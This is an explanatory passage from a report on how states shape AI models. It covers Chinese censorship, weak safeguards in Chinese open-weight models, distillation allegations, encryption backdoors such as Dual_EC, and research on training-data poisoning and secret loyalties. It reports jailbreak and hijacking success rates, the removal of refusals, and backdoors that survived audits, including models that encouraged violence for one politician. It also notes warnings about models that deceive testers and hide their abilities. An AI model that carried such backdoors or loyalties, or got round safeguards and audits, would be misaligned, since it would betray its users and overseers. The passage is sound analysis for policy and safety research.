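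Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. They compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests, but this extra gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.243) and disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Many refusals were also easy to get around. In another test, automated rewording got Chinese models to answer 74.5% of the English requests they had at first refused.

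To study what models said when they did answer, the US government's testers at CAISI asked DeepSeek and American models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI was not a disinterested tester, since the same announcement quotes the commerce secretary's boast that "American AI dominates". However, academic studies that used other questions found a similar pattern.

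### From refusing to rewriting

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a less visible kind of censorship in models that describe pictures. Seven Chinese and two Western models described 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the 1989 protests, or answered questions about them. They gave 21,708 answers in Chinese and English, and another AI model judged whether each one promoted the Chinese government's account. One answer described a column of tanks on a Beijing avenue as a "military parade", and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

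From the first to the fourth generation, Alibaba's Qwen models refused less often but gave the government's account more often. The refusal rate went from 9.0% to 5.4%, 2.0% and then 4.6%, while the share of answers that favoured the government rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. A search for typical refusal phrases would have caught fewer than 5% of the answers that favoured the government.

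With only four models, the rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.083). The newer models also differed in size and design, and wrote answers about four times as long, which gave them more chances to repeat an official phrase. The measure is partly subjective. Three human experts often disagreed about which answers favoured the government, and a second AI judge found a much smaller gap between Chinese and Western models. But both AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts marked, so the true rates are probably higher.

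China publishes its content rules, so a model that refuses a request under them is openly restricted, whereas a fluent false description hides the restriction from the reader. If Alibaba trained its models to relabel detention centres while presenting the models as ordinary image describers, that would breach model integrity, even though Chinese law encourages it. Yang and colleagues cannot show that Alibaba did this deliberately, because the models could have picked up the official wording from their training text.

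### Does the language of the question matter?

In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the Chinese model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Someone testing Kimi in English would therefore have found it much less censored than someone using it in Chinese would. These scores aren't comparable with CAISI's earlier DeepSeek results because CAISI had expanded its questions.

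*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found the reverse for some Chinese models. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan, and several of the Chinese models did worse in English. He read this as deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. Ten questions per language are far too little evidence for that conclusion, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scored most of the answers himself. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, so a neutral description of the dispute could fail.

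| Measure | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Party talking points that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with | 26% | 7% |
| Chinese image models' answers that favoured the official account | 18.7% | 7.1% |
| Chinese models' political answers that deflected without refusing | 23% | 2% |
| Taiwan questions that DeepSeek Chat passed | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The third row comes from the study by Liu and colleagues, who repeated their experiment in Chinese. In Chinese, models that had openly refused in English were more likely to give vague advice or send the user to official channels. Their open refusals also depended much less on whether a request was about China. A tester who counted only refusals could therefore conclude that the models were more open in Chinese, when they had partly replaced refusals with vague advice and referrals.

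*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by contrast, reports that three Chinese chatbots given more than 100 prompts answered almost the same way in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The chatbots were finished products, whose server filters may work in every language, whereas Yang and colleagues tested downloadable models.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's main finding came from programming tasks rather than political questions. Its researchers gave 50 tasks to R1, such as handling a payment, and added a few irrelevant words about the customer. They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these words. Another AI model scored the code for security flaws. In a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, the model's verdict on whether the code was vulnerable was right 91% of the time.

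When the researchers added no extra words to the prompt, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. Lawfare compares this with 16% for a Western open model, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the researchers told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. R1 also wrote significantly less secure code when they mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

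CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%, and writes "up to 50%" in its introduction, but the rates it gives are 19% and 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. If each combination produced 250 programs, as the method implies, 27.2% is 68 programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. Chance alone would probably produce one or two increases of that size in 120 comparisons. The similar results for Uyghurs and Falun Gong make chance a less likely explanation, but CrowdStrike gives no rates for them, so outsiders can't check how large those effects were.

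A follow-up experiment gave a more vivid result, though it is harder to measure. R1 built a website for a Uyghur group with a working sign-up page and an administrator's panel, but no check on who could open them. When the task was repeated, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate their names with something bad, and that this association spread to unrelated work. Researchers have seen a similar effect, known as emergent misalignment, in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behave badly elsewhere. Hostile descriptions of these groups in the training text could have had the same result without any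 political training by DeepSeek. Deliberate sabotage would also fit the numbers, but it would be a strange form of sabotage, since most of the code for the targets would be no worse than usual.

Choosing between these explanations would require comparing R1 before and after its political training, which only DeepSeek can do. If CrowdStrike's favoured explanation is right, a rule about political speech can make a model less safe in areas the regulator never considered, possibly without the state or the developer knowing.

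### The American order against "woke" AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples of such AI is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as America's founders. The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, including about uncertainty, and politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

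In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the rules in Trump's order into contracts. Agencies must obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as a description of the model and its usage policy, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. An agency can end the contract of a supplier that violates the terms, and the order then requires the supplier to pay for removing the model.

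Hegseth went further in his January memo, giving the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and making them a primary criterion for purchases. The memo does not explain how to measure objectivity. Unless the Pentagon publishes its questions and the models' answers, outsiders cannot tell whether a high score reflects accuracy or agreement with the administration.

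The order itself takes sides on some questions by listing diversity programmes, unconscious bias and systemic racism among its examples of ideology. Researchers disagree about how common unconscious bias is and how much it affects behaviour, and a truthful model would have to describe that disagreement. A supplier that wants to keep its contract might find it safer to have the model say little.

| | China | United States |
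|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer a chatbot to the public | Companies that sell a language model to federal agencies |
| Penalty | Fines or closure | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |
| Content | Bans political speech that threatens the state, its unity or its image | Requires truth and neutrality, and names some left-wing ideas as ideology |
| Approval before public release | Security assessment and registration | None for political content |
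| Measured effect | Many more refusals about Chinese politics, partly explained by the rules | No comparable measurement |

The two policies differ greatly in legal force. An American developer can ignore the order and still sell to customers other than the federal government, and the order advises the government to be hesitant about regulating models on the private market. A Chinese company cannot lawfully offer the public a chatbot that discusses the 1989 killings freely. But American suppliers also face pressure beyond the terms of their contracts. Trump, for example, called Anthropic "woke" and banned it from federal work.

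There is little evidence of an effect on American models. In the autumn after the July 2025 order, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political even-handedness, and both reported good results for their newest models. They might have done so without the order, since a chatbot that seems partisan loses customers. A fair test would put the same questions to a developer's government and public versions, and to models from before and after the order.

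Domestic politics explains both policies better than rivalry between states does. The Chinese rules protect the Communist Party from opposition at home, and the American order is part of a domestic argument about race and gender. Commercial motives also matter, because Chinese developers want users and American developers want contracts. But the state's role is easier to identify in China, because the government sets written requirements that developers must meet before they can have any users.

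### Influence through public text

Chinese state media can affect models whose developers have no dealings with the Chinese government. In *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that state-controlled media appears in training data, and that exposure to it can make a model give more favourable descriptions of the leaders and institutions it promotes. This can happen without any plan to influence AI, because a newspaper that praises the party for its human readers will also affect a model if the developer collects enough of it and little that contradicts it.

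The size of the effect depends on what researchers measure. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the two Western models favoured the official account in 1.6% of English answers and 6.4% of Chinese ones, a fourfold increase from a very low level. In Pan and Xu's study, American models hardly ever refused in either language. This makes sense if web text mainly influences how a model describes events, while developers decide what it refuses to discuss.

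Russia's Pravda network appears to be a more deliberate attempt to influence what models say. Its websites, about 150 in all, republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, so the group suspected that they were intended for the software that collects text for AI models and search engines.

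In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles. A few months later, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* that only 5% of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation. Another 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, but usually with a warning that the claims were unverified.

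NewsGuard chose stories the network was known to have spread, and in some prompts it treated a story as true or asked the chatbot to write it up as news. Its figure therefore shows how chatbots respond to someone already looking for these claims, and is weak evidence of what most users see. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots referred to the network mainly on subjects that few reliable sources had covered. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only the network's version, even if none of the network's articles were in its training data. A developer can address this by blocking the network's sites from search results, without retraining the model.

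## Does industrial strategy produce models with weaker safeguards?

The Chinese government restricts what chatbots say about politics, but it also wants the companies that make them to win customers at home and abroad. Other governments have similar hopes for their own AI companies, and support them with subsidies, public contracts, help with exports and exemptions from rules. Such industrial strategy could weaken safeguards in four ways, even if no official wants that result:

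- *The promoter is also the regulator.* A government that has staked money and prestige on a company loses something whenever a safety rule slows that company down. It therefore has a reason to write mild rules or enforce them gently.
- *Open weights attract users but give up control.* Foreign companies are more likely to adopt a model that they can download, adapt and run on their own machines. But anyone who downloads the model can also remove its refusals.
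- *Copying transfers ability without the safety work.* A company that distils a rival's model need not copy its refusals, and it does not get the rival's filters, monitors or test results.
- *Scarcity squeezes testing.* A company short of chips and money must choose between training its next model, serving customers and testing. Testing is the easiest to cut because customers rarely see it.

Only the first mechanism requires a government. The others can affect any company trying to catch up, so it matters how much the state added to existing pressures.

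### Open weights as an export

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus plan, which aims to raise adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan encourages open-source projects with international influence and suggests that universities give students credit for contributing to them. It also calls for work on risks such as false answers and opaque decisions.

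Chinese companies were releasing open models before the plan existed. Alibaba released its first open Qwen models in 2023, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 in January 2025. Antena 3 CNN's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială* links the Chinese preference for open models to limited hardware and investment. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot, for example, ran out of computing power and had to stop accepting new users a few days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Customers who run K3 on their own servers do not need Moonshot's chips. American export controls cause part of this shortage, so Washington may have pushed Chinese developers towards open release as much as Beijing did.

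The drawback of open release is that outsiders can remove a model's refusals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that these "abliterated" models are already online for anyone to download. American models have the same weakness. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

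A developer can still test for this danger before it releases the weights. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a harmful version to see how dangerous a criminal could make it, and postponed the release to run more safety tests. OpenAI could delay more easily than most developers because it earned its money from closed models.

### How well the safeguards of Chinese models hold up

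In September 2025 CAISI, part of NIST, compared the security of three DeepSeek models with that of four American ones. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by attackers. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

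DeepSeek has since replaced those models, but its safeguards were still weak in 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI, using requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but each of three kinds of attack succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time, with almost no loss of the model's ability.

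One of these attacks was a jailbreak that people had already published for the previous model. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have blocked a known jailbreak without recalling downloaded copies, so the failure looks more like neglect than an unavoidable result of open weights.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its safeguards as mixed:

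| Test | GLM-5.2's result | Compared with other models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with public jailbreaks | — |
| 10 tasks in turning a software flaw into a working attack, with no malicious purpose stated | Refused none | — |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered some | More than American models, fewer than other Chinese ones |
| Publicly available hijacking attacks | None succeeded | Probably more robust than other open-weight models |
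| Hijacking attacks that adapt to the model | Held out for a while | Longer than other open-weight models, less long than American closed ones |

DeepSeek and Z.ai work under the same industrial policy and the same American chip controls, so neither the policy nor the controls can fully explain why one company's model resisted attacks so much better than the other's. The companies' own choices must matter too.

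*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in a joint British and American test. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders. UK AISI and CAISI published the findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot released them.

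### What the tests can't separate

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI action plan tells it to assess "adversary AI systems". After CAISI's 2025 report, Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped the report would win support for his bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2026) cites CAISI's work to argue that the United States should "degrade China's AI developers".

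American companies also profit if customers distrust Chinese models. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware she found it suspicious that American companies were calling for a slowdown just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. She also believes the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

CAISI's political position is a reason to check its results, but there are good reasons to believe them. It published favourable findings about GLM-5.2, Britain's institute endorsed the K3 results, and FAR.AI found serious weaknesses in a DeepSeek model without CAISI's involvement. Britain is an American ally, but it has no leading AI company of its own to protect from Chinese competition.

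A bigger problem is that CAISI tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, it ran the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers had added, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without additional filters. This comparison is realistic for a company deciding whether to host a Chinese model itself, but it does not show which country's developers trained their models to refuse more reliably. CAISI acknowledges that tests on the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

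The comparison also mixes the effect of nationality with that of openness. To separate them, testers would need to attack Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability under the same conditions. The American group in CAISI's 2025 tests included gpt-oss, but NIST's summary combines its results with those of the closed models. The published tests are therefore good evidence that several leading Chinese open models are easier to misuse than leading American closed ones, but much weaker evidence that Chinese industrial policy is the reason.

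### The distillation allegations

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access limits to collect its models' answers, Just Security reports. The same month, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, though outsiders cannot check this without its records.

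The US government then took up the accusation. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their AI strategy. The agencies thought this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they described the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing but not directed by it, so even on the American account the companies made the choice themselves.

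Moonshot denied the accusations, and China's Foreign Ministry called them unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures. The ministry's reply defends distillation but does not settle whether Chinese companies used fake accounts to get around a supplier's rules. CyberScoop notes that American developers are themselves being sued for training on copyrighted work.

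The evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's outputs is suggestive but incomplete. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Such training would explain this, but K3 could also have learned some of these answers from conversations with Claude posted online. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the government had not shown enough evidence.

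Even if all the allegations are true, they don't establish that copying weakened the safeguards. Anthropic argues that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original's protections. Kratsios went further in an April memo, saying that distillation lets a company deliberately strip them out (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*). But DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request, which doesn't fit the idea of a model stripped of its protections, although its refusals were easy to get around.

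Distillation lets a developer skip safety work but doesn't force it to, since the developer can also copy the other model's cautious behavior. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid forbidden subjects. If so, DeepSeek used distillation to add a restriction that the Chinese government cares about. It could have collected refusals to help with weapons in the same way, though these alone would not have given it Anthropic's filters or monitoring. Z.ai also appears on the American agencies' list, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other Chinese models.

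### Scarce chips and small budgets

Some Chinese developers have little money for safety research. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. But its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, so it could probably have raised the money for a larger safety team. Finding weaknesses can also take little time. Struppek and colleagues estimate that their three attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro would take an attacker about three and a half hours in total. Fixing weaknesses takes more work, but a shortage of chips can't explain why a company would fail to look for them.

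The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are among the richest in China, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason they publish so few results.

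The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese developers look worse than they are. SemiAnalysis counted results only for the specific model tested, not its other versions, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. A company that tested one model carefully and released it in ten sizes would therefore score 10%. Companies may also test without publishing the results, and DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American companies, although the leading ones publish safety reports for many of their major models.

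There is no public record of a Chinese developer dropping a safety test because it lacked chips. A company would normally keep such a decision private, so it remains plausible but unproven that chip shortages reduce safety testing.

### China's own safety rules

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does at the federal level, but its rules focus on the content AI services produce and how those services treat users. No binding rule requires developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. The state could impose such a duty, since it already makes developers test their chatbots with thousands of questions, many of them political. It wants to promote the industry, but it still imposes costly rules where the Communist Party's authority is at stake. The conflict of interest in the first mechanism therefore seems to operate selectively,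 if at all. Another possible reason for the gap is that officials thought Chinese models were not yet capable enough to be dangerous.

That view appears to be changing. In September 2026 a national standards committee supervised by China's internet regulator published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Arab48 reports that it warns of models that acquire resources without permission, deceive the people who test them and hide their abilities. The framework is guidance, and its warnings don't create stricter duties for more capable models. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the life cycle of AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI Plus, has spoken publicly about the need for AI safety, so the body promoting AI may also have a say in the new rules.

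Chinese companies became more careful in the autumn, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column:

| Company | Step | Would it still protect people after someone downloads the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Limited Hy4's hacking knowledge and published an 81-page safety report with outside evaluations | Largely, because Tencent left the material out of training |
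| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probably, if Moonshot did this in training |
| Z.ai | Reviewed security before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in stages | No, but it delays access |
| DeepSeek | Commissioned an outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | No, because a test only measures the danger |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its new flagship and kept a more powerful version closed | The closed version's weights are not available to download |

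Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent trained Hy4 to find and repair software flaws but excluded material on breaking into systems. This approach suits open weights especially well because removing Hy4's refusals will not restore knowledge it never had. However, someone could train the model on the missing material at some cost, and Hy4 may have learned something about attacking software from learning to defend it.

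These changes are recent, and much of the evidence for them comes from the companies. But they show that Chinese developers can add safeguards while the state promotes AI and the rivalry with the United States continues.

### European champions

France, Germany and Italy provide the clearest example of governments opposing safety rules with national companies in mind. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, the three governments circulated a joint paper against binding duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France had high hopes for the start-up Mistral, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. Both companies had argued against the duties. Mistral's lobbying carried particular weight because Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and owned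 shares in it.

The governments wanted Europe to have companies that could compete with American ones, so this was commercial rivalry between allies more than a struggle with an adversary. They mostly lost, since the final Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The Omnibus of 2026 did not remove these duties. Less capable open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork that applies to other general-purpose models.

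Mistral released its first model in September 2023 and openly said that it had no moderation mechanism. That was two months before the joint paper, so it would be wrong to blame the model's weak safeguards on the three governments' campaign to keep such choices free of binding rules. In 2025 Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The campaign is good evidence that a government will try to shield a national champion, but nobody has shown that it changed any model's safeguards.

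### American exports and Gulf money

In July 2025 Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. Each package must include measures to secure the models, which should improve protection against theft and tampering but does not guarantee that the models will reliably refuse harmful requests. The department's role in promoting these exports may also conflict with its oversight of CAISI, which tests American models for dangerous abilities. If CAISI found a serious fault in a model that the department was promoting, publishing the finding could cost American exporters sales. There is no public sign that the department has suppressed such a finding.

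Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data to train models for research. Some of these models may need to answer questions about pathogens or nuclear materials that a public chatbot should refuse, so their safety would depend more on limiting who can use them than on training them to refuse. No evidence has emerged that the programme has weakened the safeguards of commercial models.

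Gulf states both invest in AI companies and develop models. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Abu Dhabi's government also funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which has released open-weight Falcon models since 2023. The second mechanism applies to Falcon, as to any open-weight model, but no published test has isolated the effect of state funding on Falcon's safeguards.

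An investor could also influence a developer without owning enough of it to give orders. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company needed Gulf money to stay at the frontier, although some of the profits would go to dictators. He worried that the hope of further investment could give Gulf governments soft power over the company. No developer is known to have changed a model's safeguards at a Gulf investor's request, but a company that weakened its safeguards to please an investor would have little reason to announce it.

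## Could a state secretly tamper with a model?

An intelligence service might try to change a model secretly instead of persuading its developer to change it. There is no public proof that a state has done this to a commercial AI model. But the United States has secretly weakened encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages private, and some weaknesses in encryption stayed hidden for decades.

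### What happened when governments weakened encryption

In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally sell it abroad only in "export-grade" versions, whose short keys American intelligence could break. RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can factor a certain large number, and the export rules usually limited that number to 512 bits. The government lifted most of these limits by 2000, but programmers left the weak versions in their software so that it could still connect to old systems.

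In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An eavesdropper who could alter messages in transit could make many browsers and websites use an export-grade key, then break it within hours using about $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's own. Logjam, published that May, was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a key. The weak keys were meant for foreigners, but they still left Americans exposed 15 years after the export policy ended. Nobody has publicly identified a victim of either attack.

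The export limits were at least public. The weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006 with the National Security Agency's support, was not. Encryption needs random numbers because an eavesdropper who can predict them can work out the keys. The generator stores a secret number s and uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point. It outputs most of the digits of sQ and turns sP into its next secret. Getting from sQ to sP should be practically impossible. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

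d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

so that person can turn the output into the generator's next secret and predict every later number. Guessing the missing digits takes little time.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the agency had planned it, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. By then someone else had exploited the design in firewalls made by the American company Juniper Networks. Juniper had used the generator with its own choice of Q, and in 2012 an intruder replaced that Q with another, which allowed anyone who knew the matching d to decrypt private traffic between offices. Juniper disclosed the intrusion in December 2015. Its customers included US government agencies, though it is unclear whose messages the intruder read. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Chinese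 hackers were suspected, but no government has publicly proved who was responsible.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold coding machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that both countries could read the messages. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in 2020. The victims included Iran, Argentina and several American allies. The Soviet Union and China, the most important targets, never bought the machines. Iran imprisoned one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months in 1992, although he knew nothing about the operation.

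The US government weakened export software by law, apparently weakened Dual_EC through a technical standard, and weakened Crypto AG's machines by owning the manufacturer. A government could try any of these methods with an AI developer. But tampering with a model through training would be less reliable than tampering with Dual_EC. Someone who knows Dual_EC's secret value, d, can predict the numbers it generates every time, whereas training only makes a behaviour more or less likely, and later training may remove it.

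### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. States have sabotaged other technologies. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. In a separate essay, Banerjee mentions Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Sabotage of an AI model would probably be harder to hide, because developers measure performance constantly. But a sabotaged model can score as well as before on tests and still do worse in real work, and a developer that sees the scores fall may not know why.

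Subversion ranges from the fairly obvious to the very hard to find:

- *Political bias*, which propaganda in public text can also cause, affects many answers, so testers can find it by asking enough political questions.
- *A backdoor* can stay hidden throughout testing. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on an enemy vehicle, and then fails to attack.
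- *A secret loyalty* makes a model pursue someone's interests in many situations, choosing its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence to do this well, but expect that to change.

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call the person or organisation that benefits from a secret loyalty the "principal", which could be a company executive or a hostile state. They see the difference between a backdoor and a broad loyalty as one of degree, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains. It depends on how many situations activate the behaviour and how much the model decides for itself what to do. An experiment with one trigger and one fixed response therefore provides little evidence about a broad loyalty.

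### How much poison does a backdoor need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, as researchers had assumed until recently. That requirement would protect the largest models, because they learn from so much text that no one could plant enough. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

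The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase into the ordinary training text. A hundred documents were too few to make the attack work. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

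Gibberish is easy to teach a model but not very useful to a spy. The team also taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the team had inserted it. In another test, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But here the team poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, and outsiders usually cannot reach that data.

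Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. Earlier work by Anthropic showed that backdoors can survive safety training, but the researchers had inserted them after pre-training, with full access to the model. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for larger models, or for harder behaviours such as writing insecure code. Frontier models may be hundreds of times larger than the largest one in the experiment. The study is good evidence that size alone does not protect a model, but it does not show that 250 web pages could make a frontier model secretly work for a state.

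### A loyalty that auditors missed

A secret loyalty seems to take much more training. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) described models that secretly favoured one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They were supposed to refuse when the user's views or the politician were different.

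Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 artificial conversations. All three showed the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 2.5% of the others. They also gave the 7-billion-parameter model a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply. It worked every time after training on fewer than 900 examples. An attacker who wants a flexible loyalty may therefore need far more poisoned data than one who wants a simple trigger.

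Lamerton and Roger then trained three more copies of the 7-billion-parameter model, adding harmless conversations so that poisoned ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. Each model still saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the relevant test conversations, differences that chance could explain. This suggests that adding harmless data doesn't stop a model from learning the loyalty, but it doesn't show that an attacker could succeed with fewer poisoned examples.

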